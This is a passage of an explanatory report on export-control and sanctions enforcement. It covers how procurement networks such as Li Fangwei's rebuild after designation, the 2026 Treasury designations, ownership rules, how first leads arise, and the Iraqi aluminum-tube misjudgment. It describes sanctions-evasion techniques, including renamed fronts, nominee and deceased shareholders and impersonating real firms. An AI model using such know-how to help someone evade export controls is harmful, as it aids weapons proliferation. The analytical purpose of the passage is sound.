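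The inspector general's 2026 audit of Russia enforcement found that the BIS case system can't merge data from several sources, which is one reason its specialists were searching by hand. Other BIS offices sent them company names for intelligence-related checks, but no written procedure covered these requests. In 111 of the 157 end-use checks that auditors reviewed, the case system lacked shipping records or other supporting evidence. For seven checks, specialists could not find any documents, so an analyst who later received an intercept naming one of those buyers would have no inspection file to compare it with.

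Licensing checks may be improving. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Era for Export Enforcement Likely to Endure, Official Says*, BIS's new Commerce Screening System could raise the number of applications screened each year from about 800 to the roughly 40,000 the agency was receiving. The gain would cover only buyers who apply for a license.

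## What happens to a network after its companies are sanctioned?

Suppose OFAC designates the printer importer because of the analyst's three records on the vacuum pump. US banks must freeze any of its money they hold, and foreign banks that need access to dollars will probably drop it. The importer's manager can then register a new company and use it to order the next pump. Analysts call this rebuilding of an exposed network under new names "reconstitution."

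### What is cheap to replace

To replace a sanctioned company, the manager needs a name, an address and a director for a new one. It took him years to convince the brokers that he would pay, to gain the procurement office's trust with its money, and to build up a bank record of printer imports. The new company has no such record, so a bank is more likely to question its payments for industrial equipment. The manager can save himself trouble by keeping the same brokers, premises and telephone number, but each of these can lead an analyst from the old company to the new one.

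Some invented figures show why it matters which of these a network loses. If a network needs one month to start trading under a new name, and investigators need 36 months to find and designate the new company, designations stop the network for one month in every 37, or less than 3 percent of the time. If investigators need only 12 months, the share rises to about 8 percent. If they still need 36 months but the network also loses its bank with each designation, and needs six months to find another, the share is about 14 percent. A network that runs several companies at once might not stop at all, because it can move its orders from one to another.

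### Li Fangwei and his companies

Li Fangwei, a Chinese businessman also known as Karl Lee, allegedly supplied Iran's missile program through LIMMT, a metals company in the port city of Dalian. OFAC designated LIMMT in 2006 and Li himself on 7 April 2009. That day, the Manhattan District Attorney's *Indictment of a Chinese Citizen and his Company for Violation of Sanctions* (2009) announced 118 counts against him and LIMMT over their use of New York banks. King's College London's *Li Fang Wei and LIMMIT* (2013) lists the alleged shipments, including 24.5 metric tons of maraging steel rods, which can be used in missiles and in centrifuge rotors like Khan's.

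E-mails quoted in the indictment show that Li and LIMMT repeatedly changed the company's name and bank accounts to avoid detection. LIMMT used at least nine other names and five other letterheads. Screening software compares the names on a payment with those on a sanctions list, so it did not flag the new names, and six large US banks processed the payments.

In late April 2014, the U.S. Justice Department announced federal charges alleging that Li had used front companies since 2006 for more than 165 transactions in U.S. dollars, worth about $8.5 million. Many of the front companies had LIMMT's address or a close variant of it, so a bank that compared addresses as well as names could have caught some of them.

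The government also seized about $6.9 million. US agents could not reach the money the front companies kept in Chinese banks, so they took equivalent sums from accounts those banks held in the United States. Prosecutors did not accuse the banks of wrongdoing. The seizure probably hurt the network more than another designation would have, since a bank that loses money over a customer has good reason to recover it from him or close his account. At the same time, OFAC designated eight more front companies, and the Commerce Department put nine of Li's Chinese suppliers on the Entity List.

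RFE/RL reported that China's foreign ministry rejected the charges and objected to the US using its own law to sanction Chinese companies. Li remained a fugitive, and no court has tried the allegations. Export Law Blog questioned what a prosecution could add when the US government could already designate his companies and seize their money.

The designations did make some of Li's business harder. The Chinese online marketplace Alibaba removed one of the eight companies, the graphite maker Sinotech Dalian, in November 2014, seven months after the designation, according to Project Alpha's *The great takedown* (2014). Project Alpha, a King's College London research group on illicit trade, had pointed out the listing. In 2015 and 2016 Li's companies sued Chinese firms that had refused to complete sales to them, demanding the goods and then damages for lost profits. *Karl Lee, where is he now?*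 (Liu 2018), a study for Project Alpha, found these cases in Chinese court records. Some of the firms had objected to the risk of weapons proliferation, and in other cases local export-control authorities had intervened. The lawsuits are good evidence that some suppliers had become wary, but they also show that Li's companies could still use the Chinese courts.

By 2018, Liu thought the network was in its fourth form. Its officers and owners had changed, but the main people, the factory and the companies' Chinese names had not. Li's relatives and associates appeared in the records as shareholders, sales representatives and lawyers. One shareholder was a dead woman who Liu believes was Li's mother. Local officials ordered Sinotech to stop work that September because of pollution, not missiles.

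Li may have gone to prison a year later. *The Chinese Phantom* (Giesen, Grüll and colleagues, 2023) describes the long American hunt for him, and a German documentary released the same month presents evidence that China arrested him in 2019. A neighbor told the filmmakers that Li was in jail, and US officials who had often spoken about him abruptly stopped. *Karl Lee's Network Lives On* (Krzyzaniak, 2023) calls this evidence circumstantial.

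Sinotech allegedly kept selling to Iran despite sanctions. In May 2023, US prosecutors unsealed charges against Xiangjiang Qiao, allegedly a Sinotech employee, over sales of isostatic graphite between March 2019 and September 2022. This dense, heat-resistant graphite is useful for rocket nozzles. Making it requires a special press, so the network had a strong reason to keep the factory even though OFAC had named it in 2014. The network allegedly received two payments through the US financial system in 2020 and 2021 using Lexing International Trade, a company that public sources had not previously linked to it. It seems to have replaced only the part of its operation that was visible to US banks.

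Each of these payments was for several thousand dollars, while the transactions in the 2014 charges averaged about $50,000. The trade may have shrunk, or the network may have moved most of its payments out of dollars. The filmmakers found the factory deserted and its machinery rusted in August 2021. Krzyzaniak nevertheless thinks it was active, because a satellite image from that October shows a truck at the warehouse and the company was still legally registered in 2023. Li's younger brother, who owns 76 percent of Sinotech and manages it, also reportedly said it was running. If Li really was in prison, his relatives and staff kept the business going without him.

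### Recognizing a successor

Li's companies had many English names, which are easy to change. Sinotech Carbon, TST Carbon and Dalian Zhongchuang Carbon are all English names for one company, which has a single Chinese name. An analyst who finds the Chinese name can look up the company's owners, officers and court cases. A bank that sees only an English name on a payment may be unable to match it to the sanctioned company.

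Addresses can last even longer than names. The OFAC entry for Li, as reproduced by FEOC Platform, a site that copies official lists, gives LIMMT's address as suite 2501-2508 of a building on Xinkai Road in Dalian. Liu named the same suite in 2018 as one of Li's two most likely locations. According to King's College London, Aban Commercial and Industrial, allegedly a customer of Li's in Iran, used the same post office box as Electro Sanam, which the United Nations had designated in 2008 as a front for Iran's missile program. A post office box is easy to change, so its reuse looks like carelessness.

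Products can also link a successor to its predecessor, because suppliers and technical knowledge carry over. *Carbon Fiber Network Evolves Following Sanctions, U.S. Export Controls* (2019), by Kharon, a company that sells sanctions research, describes front companies that were still marketing carbon fiber and laboratory technology and had ties to people already sanctioned for helping Iran's ballistic missile program. Carbon fiber is useful for missile bodies because it is strong and light, but it is also used in bicycles and aircraft, so the product alone would not have identified the network. The ties to sanctioned people make the case much stronger. An advertisement shows that a company is willing to sell, which is weaker evidence than a delivery.

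A company's sudden switch to a different product can also be suspicious. LIMMT dealt in metals, and King's College London argues that its alleged attempt to buy 400 gyroscopes should have raised questions. But this kind of switch can't be detected in a successor company that starts with no trading record, because there are no earlier products to compare against.

If the buyer stays the same, investigators can look for its new suppliers. The U.S. Treasury designated three companies in Hong Kong and mainland China for supplying NSMI, a subsidiary of an Iranian company that buys drone parts. One of them, JP Oriental, had shipped to NSMI for several years. A newly sanctioned company may therefore be an old supplier that investigators have only just found, so counting new designations would overstate how often networks rebuild.

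### The 2026 designations

During the war with Iran, the U.S. Treasury has designated groups of alleged procurers every month or two. On 10 June it named five people and four companies, according to its notice *Economic Fury Disrupts Foreign Networks Supporting Iran's Military and Weapons Programs* (2026). Three of the people worked for Mustad, a Hong Kong company that OFAC had designated on 8 May over alleged weapons purchases for Iran's Revolutionary Guards. OFAC also named Mustad's wholly owned subsidiary in Shanghai. OFAC's rules had already frozen the subsidiary's US assets in May because of its parent's designation, so naming it in June mainly gave banks another name to screen for.

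On 15 July the U.S. Treasury sanctioned seven targets in Iran, Russia, Italy and Nigeria. Its *Treasury Targets Global Network Procuring Weapons for Iranian Regime* (2026) alleges that Behrouz Namazi, head of an Iranian aviation company, sought weapons for Iran's Revolutionary Guards through a Nigerian intermediary, and that the finance chief of a Russian air transport company helped him.

The ten targets of the 29 September round included EC Mojo Technology, a Hong Kong company that allegedly supplied electronic components to Kavoshcom, an Iranian procurer. Kavoshcom allegedly bought for the manufacturer of Iran's Shahed drones and for an organization that works on solid-fuel ballistic missiles. JNS's *US sanctions 10 individuals, entities tied to Iranian military procurement networks* reports that OFAC also designated EC Mojo's representative, Li Fen, and Kavoshcom's director and representative.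 Naming these people makes it harder for them to appear as directors of a new company, if banks and suppliers check directors. The other targets were the defense ministry's agent in Beijing, a Pakistani arms businessman, and three of his companies.

Only four of the 26 targets in these three rounds have a stated link to a company designated earlier in 2026, and those four are the Mustad staff and subsidiary. Most of the others were additional parts of Iran's procurement effort. The Treasury may not have found any successors yet, or the designated companies may still be trading under their old names with customers who ignore US sanctions.

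The Treasury says the September designations are meant to weaken Iran's ability to rebuild its weapons programs and to raise costs for those who help it buy. Arab News quotes Brett Erickson of Obsidian Risk Advisers as saying the designations will do little to stop Iran from launching missiles and drones in the Strait of Hormuz.

Both could be right, because higher costs don't necessarily mean fewer launches. In the pump case, the broker kept $6,000 on a $40,000 pump, or 15 percent. If a designation forces the network to add a second broker who charges 15 percent on top, the pump costs $52,900 instead of $46,000. A small trader might give up at that price, but a state at war would pay it. Erickson's view also fits the history of the drone manufacturer, which had been under US sanctions for years, as The Insider points out, while it allegedly continued to receive electronics. The Treasury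 has published no prices to support its claim. Its June release cites tens of billions of dollars in disrupted revenue, but that figure covers the wider campaign against Iran's income, including oil, and doesn't measure component prices.

### What ownership rules catch

OFAC's 50 percent rule froze the Mustad subsidiary's assets automatically. The rule covers any company at least half owned by designated parties, even if the company itself isn't listed. Until September 2025 the Entity List had no such rule, so a listed company could set up a subsidiary under another name, and exporters could often sell to it without a license. Kelley Drye's *BIS Extends Suspension Of The Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) says some companies did this to get around the lists.

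The BIS affiliates rule extended the license requirements to companies that listed parties own by 50 percent or more, individually or together. Kharon explains how this works through a chain of companies. Suppose listed companies A and B own 35 and 15 percent of company C, which owns 50 percent of company D. C is restricted because the shares add up to 50 percent, and D is restricted because C owns half of it. If the rule multiplied the shares along the chain, A and B would have only a 25 percent interest in D, and D would not be restricted.

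The rule applies only down the ownership chain, so it doesn't restrict a listed company's parent or sister companies. Listing Poly Technologies, for example, would not have restricted Surpass Commercial, another subsidiary of Poly Group. The rule also doesn't cover companies that a listed party controls without owning half, but BIS treats a large minority stake as a red flag. An exporter that knows a foreign customer has a listed owner must find out the owner's percentage stake, or apply for a license if it can't.

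A network can avoid an ownership rule by putting the shares in someone else's name. If Li opened a company with his brother as the registered owner, the registry would show Li's share as zero, and the rule would apply only if the brother were also on a list. Using a dead woman's name works the same way and leaves investigators with no registered owner to question. Selling to a front for a listed company would probably still be illegal, whoever owns the shares, but the exporter would have to recognize it as a front. Ownership rules therefore work best against large companies with accurate records and ordinary subsidiaries.

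A network can also evade both kinds of rule by impersonating a legitimate business, whose name and owners would pass every check. In *Economic Fury Targets Iranian Network Defrauding U.S. Firms to Supply Tehran's Military*, the U.S. Treasury accuses an Iranian network of posing as real American companies to buy restricted goods. A seller could discover the fraud by calling the real company on a number that didn't come from the order.

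BIS suspended the affiliates rule for a year from 10 November 2025, about six weeks after publishing it, and has since extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) links the suspension to the trade truce with China, in which Beijing suspended its restrictions on rare earth exports in return. The law firm says exporters must still establish the ownership percentage, but that seems doubtful because the BIS notice suspends the rule's changes to Part 732 of the regulations, which contains the red flags.

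### Has anyone measured the effect?

No published study seems to measure how long networks take to reconstitute, how much their prices rise after a designation, or how many companies they register in response. The closest thing to a rate is Liu's count of four forms of the network by 2018. If the first was LIMMT before its designation in 2006, the network changed three times in twelve years, or about once every four years. That interval is a poor guide to how long each change took, which may have been only days.

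Thomson Reuters reports that BIS expected the one-year suspension of its ownership rule to reduce license applications by about 245, less than 1 percent of the number it processed in 2025. This could mean that few sales involve the subsidiaries the rule covers, or that BIS expected most exporters to drop the customer rather than apply.

Company registries could provide better evidence. An analyst could count the new companies that share an address or officer with a designated company, in the year before and the year after its designation. The analyst would need to make the same count for similar companies that were never designated, because trading hubs register many new firms anyway. The count would still miss any company with a new address and a nominee director.

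### Exposing a network or keeping sight of it

Designating a company lets banks and suppliers know whom to refuse, but, like an arrest, it can also cause an intelligence service to lose track of the network. Officials who kept watching Khan's network were eventually able to seize a shipload of centrifuge parts.

Aaron Arnold, a former FBI analyst, told Giesen and colleagues that the agencies knew which flights Li took to Iran and whom he met there. They still could not arrest him because he lived in China, which opposed the US sanctions. Arnold also said Li set up companies faster than investigators could trace them.

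Designations also gave prosecutors grounds for a criminal case. Once OFAC had listed LIMMT and Li, both needed a license to do business through US banks, so each hidden dollar payment became a possible crime. The e-mails about changing names and accounts helped show that the evasion was deliberate. Investigators can also seize a network's money before they publish its companies' names. A judge issued the first seizure warrant for Li's money in December 2013, four months before the public announcement, and the second only days before it. Publishing the names first would have given Li time to empty the accounts.

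Investigators also have to decide how much detail to publish. An address or telephone number in a designation helps a supplier recognize a successor company, but the network also learns from it what to change. Li's network was apparently not worried about this, since in 2018 Liu could still connect him to the office suite listed in his OFAC entry.

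## How much does detection depend on human error, greed and defection?

Mistakes like Li Fangwei's apparent reuse of a published address have encouraged the idea that people expose procurement networks by being careless, greedy or disloyal, and that data analysis only fills in the details. To test that idea, we need to know the first lead in each case, the information that made investigators suspect a particular buyer or seller. It is often different from the evidence that convicts him.

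### An anonymous tip about spark gaps

Asher Karni, a former Israeli army major, dealt in electronics from his home in Cape Town. In June 2003 Humayun Khan, a businessman in Islamabad and no relation of A.Q. Khan, asked him for triggered spark gaps. These fast electrical switches are used in hospital machines that break up kidney stones, but they can also detonate nuclear weapons. Exporters needed a US license to send them to Pakistan but not to South Africa, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *South African resident sentenced for trafficking in nuclear detonators and other commodities* (2005).

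Karni first asked PerkinElmer's French sales representative, who wanted a written promise that the switches would stay in South Africa. Karni then declined Khan's order. Khan urged him to try another source, and nine hours later Karni replied "WILL DO." He ordered 200 switches from PerkinElmer through a broker in New Jersey.

Karni's cover story was poor. Mother Jones' *The Middleman* (2005) reports that his office named a hospital in Soweto as the end user. A urologist there said the hospital had bought its only kidney-stone machine in November 2004, more than a year after the order. PerkinElmer's spokesman said customers usually wanted five or six switches. The Christian Science Monitor's *A tale of oscilloscopes ... and proliferation risks* adds that Karni also invented a company and its manager. The company's only employee was Karni's assistant, who told callers that the manager was away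 on business.

In July 2003 someone in South Africa called a US Commerce Department hotline. The caller knew about the New Jersey broker and the plan to send the switches on to Pakistan. An agent on the case told PBS's *Underground Market* that the informant sent accurate information almost daily, and PBS reported that it included Karni's e-mails. PerkinElmer agreed to disable the switches before shipping them. In October agents tracked the first 66 to Cape Town, then through the United Arab Emirates to Pakistan.

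On 11 December police searched Karni's office while US agents searched the broker's. Karni's lawyer suggested he talk to American officials in Pretoria. Karni instead flew to Denver for a ski vacation, and agents arrested him at the airport on 1 January 2004. He pleaded guilty that September. Prosecutors later indicted Khan, who denied involvement and called himself a scapegoat.

Nobody has publicly identified the caller. The obvious suspect is Eagle Technology, Karni's former employer. In 2001 Eagle hired a private detective and found that Karni was helping a former colleague undercut it in its own market. It fired him, he contested the dismissal, and its lawyer collected old e-mails from his office computer. Those e-mails can't have been the source of the tip, because Karni had left Eagle months before the spark-gap order, so somebody was reading his current mail. Eagle's lawyer told Mother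 Jones that he would like to think the tip came from Eagle, but said it didn't come from him.

Seema Gahlaut, an export-control researcher, guessed that there was a fifty-fifty chance investigators would never have found Karni's deals without the tip. Karni's earlier career supports this guess, since Fabricius, Meyer and Schmidt report that he was already smuggling on the side in the 1990s.

The shipping data would have been little help to analysts. Frontline/World's *The Conversation* (2005) found that the broker's export declaration named Karni's company as the end user, gave the wrong classification number and described the switches as electrical splices and couplings. (The broker's president told Mother Jones, through a spokesperson, that the company had been cleared.) No licensing officer saw the order, since the switches didn't need a license for South Africa. The best clue was the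 quantity, which PerkinElmer knew. It asked for the end user's name, but the broker told Karni that this was just for PerkinElmer's files.

### A case with no public beginning

On 15 October 2026 Sweden extradited Alexander Suvorov, a 52-year-old Russian, to the United States. According to the criminal complaint, as reported by the American news site Townhall, prosecutors allege that from about March 2022 to April 2023 he led a network that bought American electronic components through front companies in Hong Kong, including GS Group Limited, and sent them to Russia. Some of the parts can be used in military radar and communications. He and his companies allegedly wired money directly to the American sellers. He faces three conspiracy counts, covering money laundering, smuggling and export violations. He has not been tried, and he denies the charges, according to the Russian tabloid Life.ru.

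Suvorov did not reach New York until three and a half years after the last of the alleged purchases. The Moscow Times (2026) reported that Sweden's security service had arrested an unnamed Russian in late December 2025 on a US warrant from the previous summer. The dates and accusations match Suvorov's case. In September 2026 Duane Morris' *Sweden* (2026) noted reports that Sweden's Supreme Court had approved the extradition.

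The public account does not explain how investigators first noticed him. The Justice Department did not address it when announcing the extradition, and the Swedish service refused to give details because it was assisting another country's investigation. A bank could have reported the wires, a seller could have grown suspicious, an associate could have talked, or an analyst could have found GS Group in shipping records. Nothing made public makes any of these more likely than the others.

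Once reporters had Suvorov's name, The Insider's *Sweden extradites to the U.S. a Russian national* established that he owned GS Group under his own name, flew regularly to Hong Kong, and had links to at least ten Russian companies, one of which had supplied Russian defense plants. If the allegations are true, a seller who looked up the owner of GS Group would have found a strong red flag. But the same searches would have been little help to someone trying to pick GS Group out from all the other trading companies in Hong Kong.

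### Ten first leads

Routine checks are especially hard to classify. Bloomberg's *Accused Russian Agent Sent to US Over Scheme to Aid Ukraine Invasion* (2023) reports that Estonian authorities detained Vadim Konoshchenok at the border in October 2022 with about 35 types of chips and other components. US prosecutors say he was a Russian intelligence officer. The Estonian officers may have searched him by chance or been waiting for him.

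In another Estonian case, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Estonian National Extradited* describes electronics that authorities found at the Russian border, among the groceries in Andrey Shevlyakov's car and in its spare-tire compartment. The search was probably not the first lead, although it looks lucky. ERR News' *Estonia extradites citizen to US on Russia strategic supply charges* reports that the United States had put him and his companies on a sanctions list in 2012.

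| Case | First lead | Type | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A.Q. Khan's alleged offer to Iraq, discovered in 1995 | Papers that inspectors found after Hussein Kamel defected | Defector | Whether the memo was genuine |
| A.Q. Khan's sales to Libya, 2000 | Undisclosed | Possibly a recruited insider or an intercept | When the Tinners began to help the CIA |
| Karni, 2003 | Call to a US hotline | Anonymous tip | Who called, and why |
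| Li Fangwei, listed from 2006 | Undisclosed | Possibly payments, which later supported the charges | How officials first noticed his company |
| TE Connectivity's military customers, 2017 | Report through the company's internal system | Whistleblower | Whether BIS already suspected anything |
| TE Connectivity's sales to a hypersonics center, 2019 | Distributor's e-mail, which an employee reported | Careless message | Whether screeners would have found it later |
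| Importer near a Pakistani enrichment site | Model that looked for unusual shipments | Data analysis | Whether the purchases were illicit |
| Buyer of fluid-system parts, 2022 | Bank's report that a Central Asian company had replaced the Russian payer | Payment | Whether the trade was lawful |
| Konoshchenok, 2022 | Undisclosed | Possibly a routine check | Whether officers expected him |
| Suvorov, charged by 2025 | Undisclosed | Unknown | Everything before the warrant |

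People supplied the first lead in four of the ten cases, and records in two. The source of the first lead in the other four is undisclosed, so people could have started anywhere from four to eight of the ten. The ten cases are also not a random sample, because well-documented cases tend to be ones where somebody talked or a company confessed.

None of the ten cases clearly began with a seller's report about a customer, perhaps because sellers can resist a suspicious order without reporting it. In Karni's case, the French representative asked for assurances, and a New York firm that had sold him one oscilloscope balked at an order for 36 more when he asked it to keep quiet about the end user. Both made the deal harder for him, but there is no public sign that either told the authorities.

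### How profit and convenience expose a network

A broker who works for profit has reason to take on more than one customer. Karni's plea covered exports to both Pakistan and India, though India said it had found no evidence that its government agencies bought anything through him, according to Dawn's *India denies buying N-parts from Israel*. His side business also competed with his employer, Eagle, which would otherwise have had no reason to hire a detective. A.Q. Khan also took on another customer, on a larger scale, when he sold to Libya, and this gave Western agencies a second country in which to look for his equipment.

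Bargaining over price can also produce evidence. Konoshchenok allegedly wrote in an e-mail that he couldn't charge less than 10 percent because the item was under sanctions, which helps a prosecutor prove that he knew the sale was forbidden. If a broker overcharges, the buyer will probably ask others for quotes, and each inquiry reaches another person who might report it.

Arrested intermediaries can also trade information for shorter sentences. Karni faced 87 to 108 months under the sentencing guidelines, but the judge gave him 36 for his substantial assistance to the government. PBS reports that his confession led to Khan's indictment. Offers of leniency usually come after an arrest, so they rarely provide the first lead on the person who accepts, but they may well provide the first lead on his customers or suppliers.

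Leniency has no value to someone no court can reach. Karni, Konoshchenok and Suvorov were all detained abroad or at a border. Khan stayed in Pakistan, and Li stayed in China.

Written records are useful to the parties in a covert deal because they don't fully trust one another. Karni e-mailed Khan that he had sent the documents for the 66 switches to the bank and wanted payment as soon as possible. Without those papers he would have had little evidence if Khan refused to pay. The roughly 30 e-mails in the public record were enough to reconstruct the deal, though they are only part of the correspondence and the two men probably also used phone and fax. Li's companies sued their suppliers, leaving details of their purchases in Chinese court files.

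Reusing names and addresses saves time and helps customers recognize a supplier. The Wisconsin Project found that Pegasus, the trading company in the United Arab Emirates, named NESTACC and its owner as its local agents in a 2018 bid for a contract with a Pakistani state oil and gas company. The bid was not necessarily illegal, but it connected the two companies in a public document. Pegasus might have lost the contract if it had hidden the connection.

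### What rewards have produced

Rewards might persuade more insiders to talk, but there is little evidence yet of what they achieve in procurement cases. Mayer Brown (2026) reports that FinCEN's reward program, which covers money laundering and sanctions violations, received at least 270 unique tips from 2021 to May 2024. There is no breakdown of how many concerned export fraud or led to a case.

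FinCEN's whistleblower program has also been slow to start. On 1 April 2026, more than five years after the program was created, FinCEN published draft procedures for paying awards, according to Covington's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Implement Its Whistleblower Program* (2026). Constantine Cannon, a law firm that represents whistleblowers, quotes FinCEN as saying it would begin paying once the rule was final, so at that point the program had drawn tips but paid no awards. Subject to Inquiry's *300 Million Reasons to Talk* (2026) describes a $300 million fund and a tip portal that opened in February.

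Informants can receive 10 to 30 percent of the penalties, and Latham & Watkins notes that people outside the United States are eligible. Informants can submit a tip anonymously through a lawyer but must reveal their identity before they collect. That requirement might have deterred Karni's informant, who has stayed anonymous for more than twenty years.

For a reward to be paid, penalties must also exceed $1 million, and the Treasury or the attorney general must bring the case under certain laws. TE Connectivity's $5.8 million settlement was large enough, but it was with the Commerce Department, so it does not seem to qualify. Karni expected to make about $80,000 from the spark gaps, and he went to prison instead of paying a large fine. The reward is therefore most attractive to employees of banks and big companies. A clerk at a small front company may know more about the real buyer, but her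 employer may have little money for the government to collect.

The Justice Department started a separate pilot program, also aimed at companies, in 2024 and extended it to corporate sanctions offenses in 2025, according to Paul Weiss' *Race to Report*.

### Why public cases misstate the mix

Criminal complaints are a poor guide to how a case began. In one, an FBI agent who investigates export violations explains in a footnote that the complaint is meant to include only the facts needed to establish probable cause for an arrest. Prosecutors can therefore leave out the first lead, especially if it came from an intercept or an active source.

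The Karni case shows how easily a tip can drop out of the record. In a 2011 presentation to a nonproliferation audience, *A Few Notes on "Extradition & Prosecutorial Difficulties" in Counterproliferation Investigations*, Steven Pelak, then a senior Justice Department official, wrote only that agents "learned" of the planned purchase in July 2003 (Pelak, 2011). He was discussing extradition, so he had no need to mention the tip, but someone who had only his slides might credit the agents or their databases with discovering it.

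Some kinds of leads are more likely to become public than others. Officials can mention an anonymous caller without exposing him, and a company that wants a lower penalty will publicize its own internal report. Private research groups publish their data analysis because that is their product, but bank reports and intercepts usually stay secret. Adding a fixed share for hidden cases therefore can't correct the public totals.

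A case may also begin with data and depend on a person only later. Suppose an analyst notices odd imports by a trading company, agents visit one of its suppliers, and a salesman there hands over his e-mails. Prosecutors could truthfully build their account around the salesman, even though agents found him through import data. Conversely, an informant might name a company, and an agency might then use shipping records to justify listing it.

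Public cases also overrepresent careless networks. Suppose, hypothetically, that 40 of 100 networks are careless and 60 are careful, and that investigators find half of the careless ones and 5 percent of the careful ones. They would expose 20 careless networks and 3 careful ones. A researcher who studied only those 23 could conclude that nearly all networks make serious mistakes, although only 40 percent do.

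The claim that people catch networks is well supported for Karni and TE Connectivity but unproven as a general rule. A narrower, stronger claim is that people may matter more for proving a case than for starting one. Trade data can show that a company bought suspicious goods, but it rarely shows who ordered them or whether the seller knew. Investigators usually need a message or a witness to establish those facts.

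### What a buyer would have to lack

For the human leads to disappear, a buyer would have to lack all of these:

- A colleague, former employer or competitor with both a grievance and access to its messages. Karni's informant had the access, whatever his motive.
- Brokers who take other customers or cheat their employers.
- Intermediaries who could shorten a prison sentence by talking. A network could meet this condition by using only people in countries that won't arrest them, though it would then have fewer sellers and banks to choose from.
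- Written records that name the real buyer and that police, banks or a court could obtain. Without them, the parties would need another way to settle disputes over payment.
- Any need to keep a familiar name, address or director in order to win business.
- Suppliers whose employees might report a sale. The buyer can't control this, however disciplined its own people are.

Human buyers would find it hard to meet even the first three conditions; whether AI systems would find it easier is a separate question. A buyer that met all six would still have to pay for the goods and take delivery. Investigators could still use bank reports, shipping records and parts in captured weapons, but they would have to find the buyer without a tip about where to look.

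## How often do these methods miss a network or misjudge a purchase?

Nobody can give an error rate for these methods, because investigators don't know which networks they have missed and rarely disclose when they have accused someone wrongly. The known failures fall into four groups, each with a different remedy.

Sometimes nobody detects a network. In November 1990, US intelligence agencies had not detected an organized Iraqi nuclear weapons program, so they judged that Iraq probably would not have a bomb until the late 1990s. But Iraq had built four centrifuges by 1990, two of them with imported carbon fiber rotors. *Case Study*, the presidential commission's chapter on Iraq, reports that the agencies discovered how large the program was only after the 1991 Gulf War.

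Sometimes governments know about a network and tolerate it, as Washington did with Khan's in the 1980s. Even after that network was exposed, few of the 30 to 40 countries where it operated had prosecuted anyone, according to a South African diplomat cited in *Nuclear Black Markets*, Albright's 2007 testimony to Congress.

Governments may also act too late. Libya already had drawings for a nuclear weapon when the BBC China reached Taranto.

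Lastly, investigators may misread a purchase, either by suspecting an innocent buyer or by mistaking what a covert buyer wants the goods for.

More trade data might reveal an undetected network, but it wouldn't make a government act against one it tolerates. Fear of missing a weapons program can also lead analysts to misjudge a purchase. After Iraq surprised them in 1991, analysts worried throughout 2002 that it was fooling them again, and that fear shaped how they interpreted its order for aluminum tubes.

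### The order for 60,000 tubes

In 2000 Iraq's Military Industrialization Commission, which produced and bought the country's arms, secretly asked a Baghdad trader to buy 60,000 aluminum tubes. Albright (2003), in *Iraq's Aluminum Tubes*, reconstructs the order from interviews with middlemen and IAEA findings. The trader contacted companies in Jordan, including one owned by Bashir Ibrahim, who had worked with the commission for 20 years. Ibrahim found an Australian dealer, Garry Cordukes, who placed the order with Kam Kiu, a Chinese factory. The tubes cost about $15 each, or $900,000 in all.

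Australian officials learned of the order and asked Cordukes for a sample in spring 2001. Cordukes didn't know how they had found out, but he had discussed the order openly by phone, fax and e-mail. About 2,000 tubes left Hong Kong that May. The Chinese government then asked Kam Kiu to stop production, and the factory withheld the original bill of lading, without which nobody could collect the tubes in Jordan.

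When Cordukes asked what the tubes were for, Ibrahim said that a Canadian firm would machine them into flanges and pulleys for cars. Cordukes then received a letter from the firm signed by a Bob Abraham. When Albright later telephoned Abraham, the man who answered said he was Ibrahim. By then the Jordanian government had seized the container.

The order had many features of covert nuclear procurement, including intermediaries, a transit country and a false end use. But UN resolutions prohibited Iraq from importing these tubes for any purpose outside UN supervision, so a buyer of rocket parts had the same reason to lie as a buyer of centrifuge parts. The seizure enforced the embargo regardless of the tubes' intended use.

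### Rockets or centrifuges?

The CIA concluded that the tubes were for centrifuge rotors. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Iraq* (2001) takes a similar view. It describes a network of front companies seeking the tubes and estimates that Iraq could use them to build a set of working centrifuges in five to seven years.

The tubes were made of 7075-T6, a strong, heat-treated aluminum alloy. CIA analysts compared them with two old centrifuge designs, the Beams and Zippe types. Energy Department experts, who had access to the US nuclear laboratories, thought the tubes were for 81-millimeter artillery rockets, as did IAEA inspectors. Iraq had copied these rockets from the Italian Medusa, and after the 1991 war it had declared a stock of 160,000 tubes for them.

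| | Tubes ordered in 2000 | Iraq's earlier rocket tubes | Zippe-type rotor | Beams-type rotor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diameter | 81 mm | 81 mm | About 58 to 100 mm | About 78 mm (inside) |
| Length | 900 mm | 900 mm | Less than about 400 mm for an 81 mm rotor | About 1,016 mm |
| Wall | 3.3 mm | 3.3 mm | About 0.3 to 1 mm | About 6.3 mm |

CIA analysts argued that Iraq, which had worked on a Beams-type centrifuge in the late 1980s, would build whatever centrifuge it could, even an outdated one. They also thought the tubes' alloy was too strong for a rocket and the tolerances (the permitted deviations from each dimension) too tight. The Army's experts on conventional weapons agreed, but the Army's two main rocket analysts later said they had not known the dimensions of Iraq's existing rockets. In September 2002 a CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Medusa rocket, but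 the agency refused because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges.

Oak Ridge National Laboratory found that a centrifuge with rotors the diameter of the tubes Iraq was seeking could enrich uranium, but that an Iraqi prototype from before the Gulf War had four to five times the capacity. Iraq was seeking enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000 centrifuges. The Energy Department pointed out that no country secretly seeking a bomb had ever run so many.

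The public heard a simpler version. On 8 September 2002, The New York Times reported that US officials believed the tubes were for centrifuges. That day, national security advisor Condoleezza Rice said on CNN that they were only "suited for nuclear weapons programs." President Bush repeated the claim to the UN four days later. In an October estimate, most intelligence agencies called the purchases "compelling evidence" that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program, but the Energy Department and the State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed about the tubes.

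The Energy Department still thought that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program, because of other purchases and signs. *Iraq* (2002), a declassified US paper from 13 September, similarly judges that the tubes were probably for conventional weapons but that other indicators showed Iraq intended to revive the program. Only the State Department's bureau rejected both the nuclear explanation for the tubes and the claim that Iraq was rebuilding the program.

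IAEA inspectors returned to Iraq and interviewed the people involved. In March 2003, before the invasion, the agency's director told the Security Council that the inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq wanted the tubes for anything but rockets. After the war, the Iraq Survey Group, which the United States sent to search for banned weapons, concluded that the purchases were "best explained by" Iraq's efforts to make 81-millimeter rockets. It found no sign of a program to design an 81-millimeter aluminum rotor.

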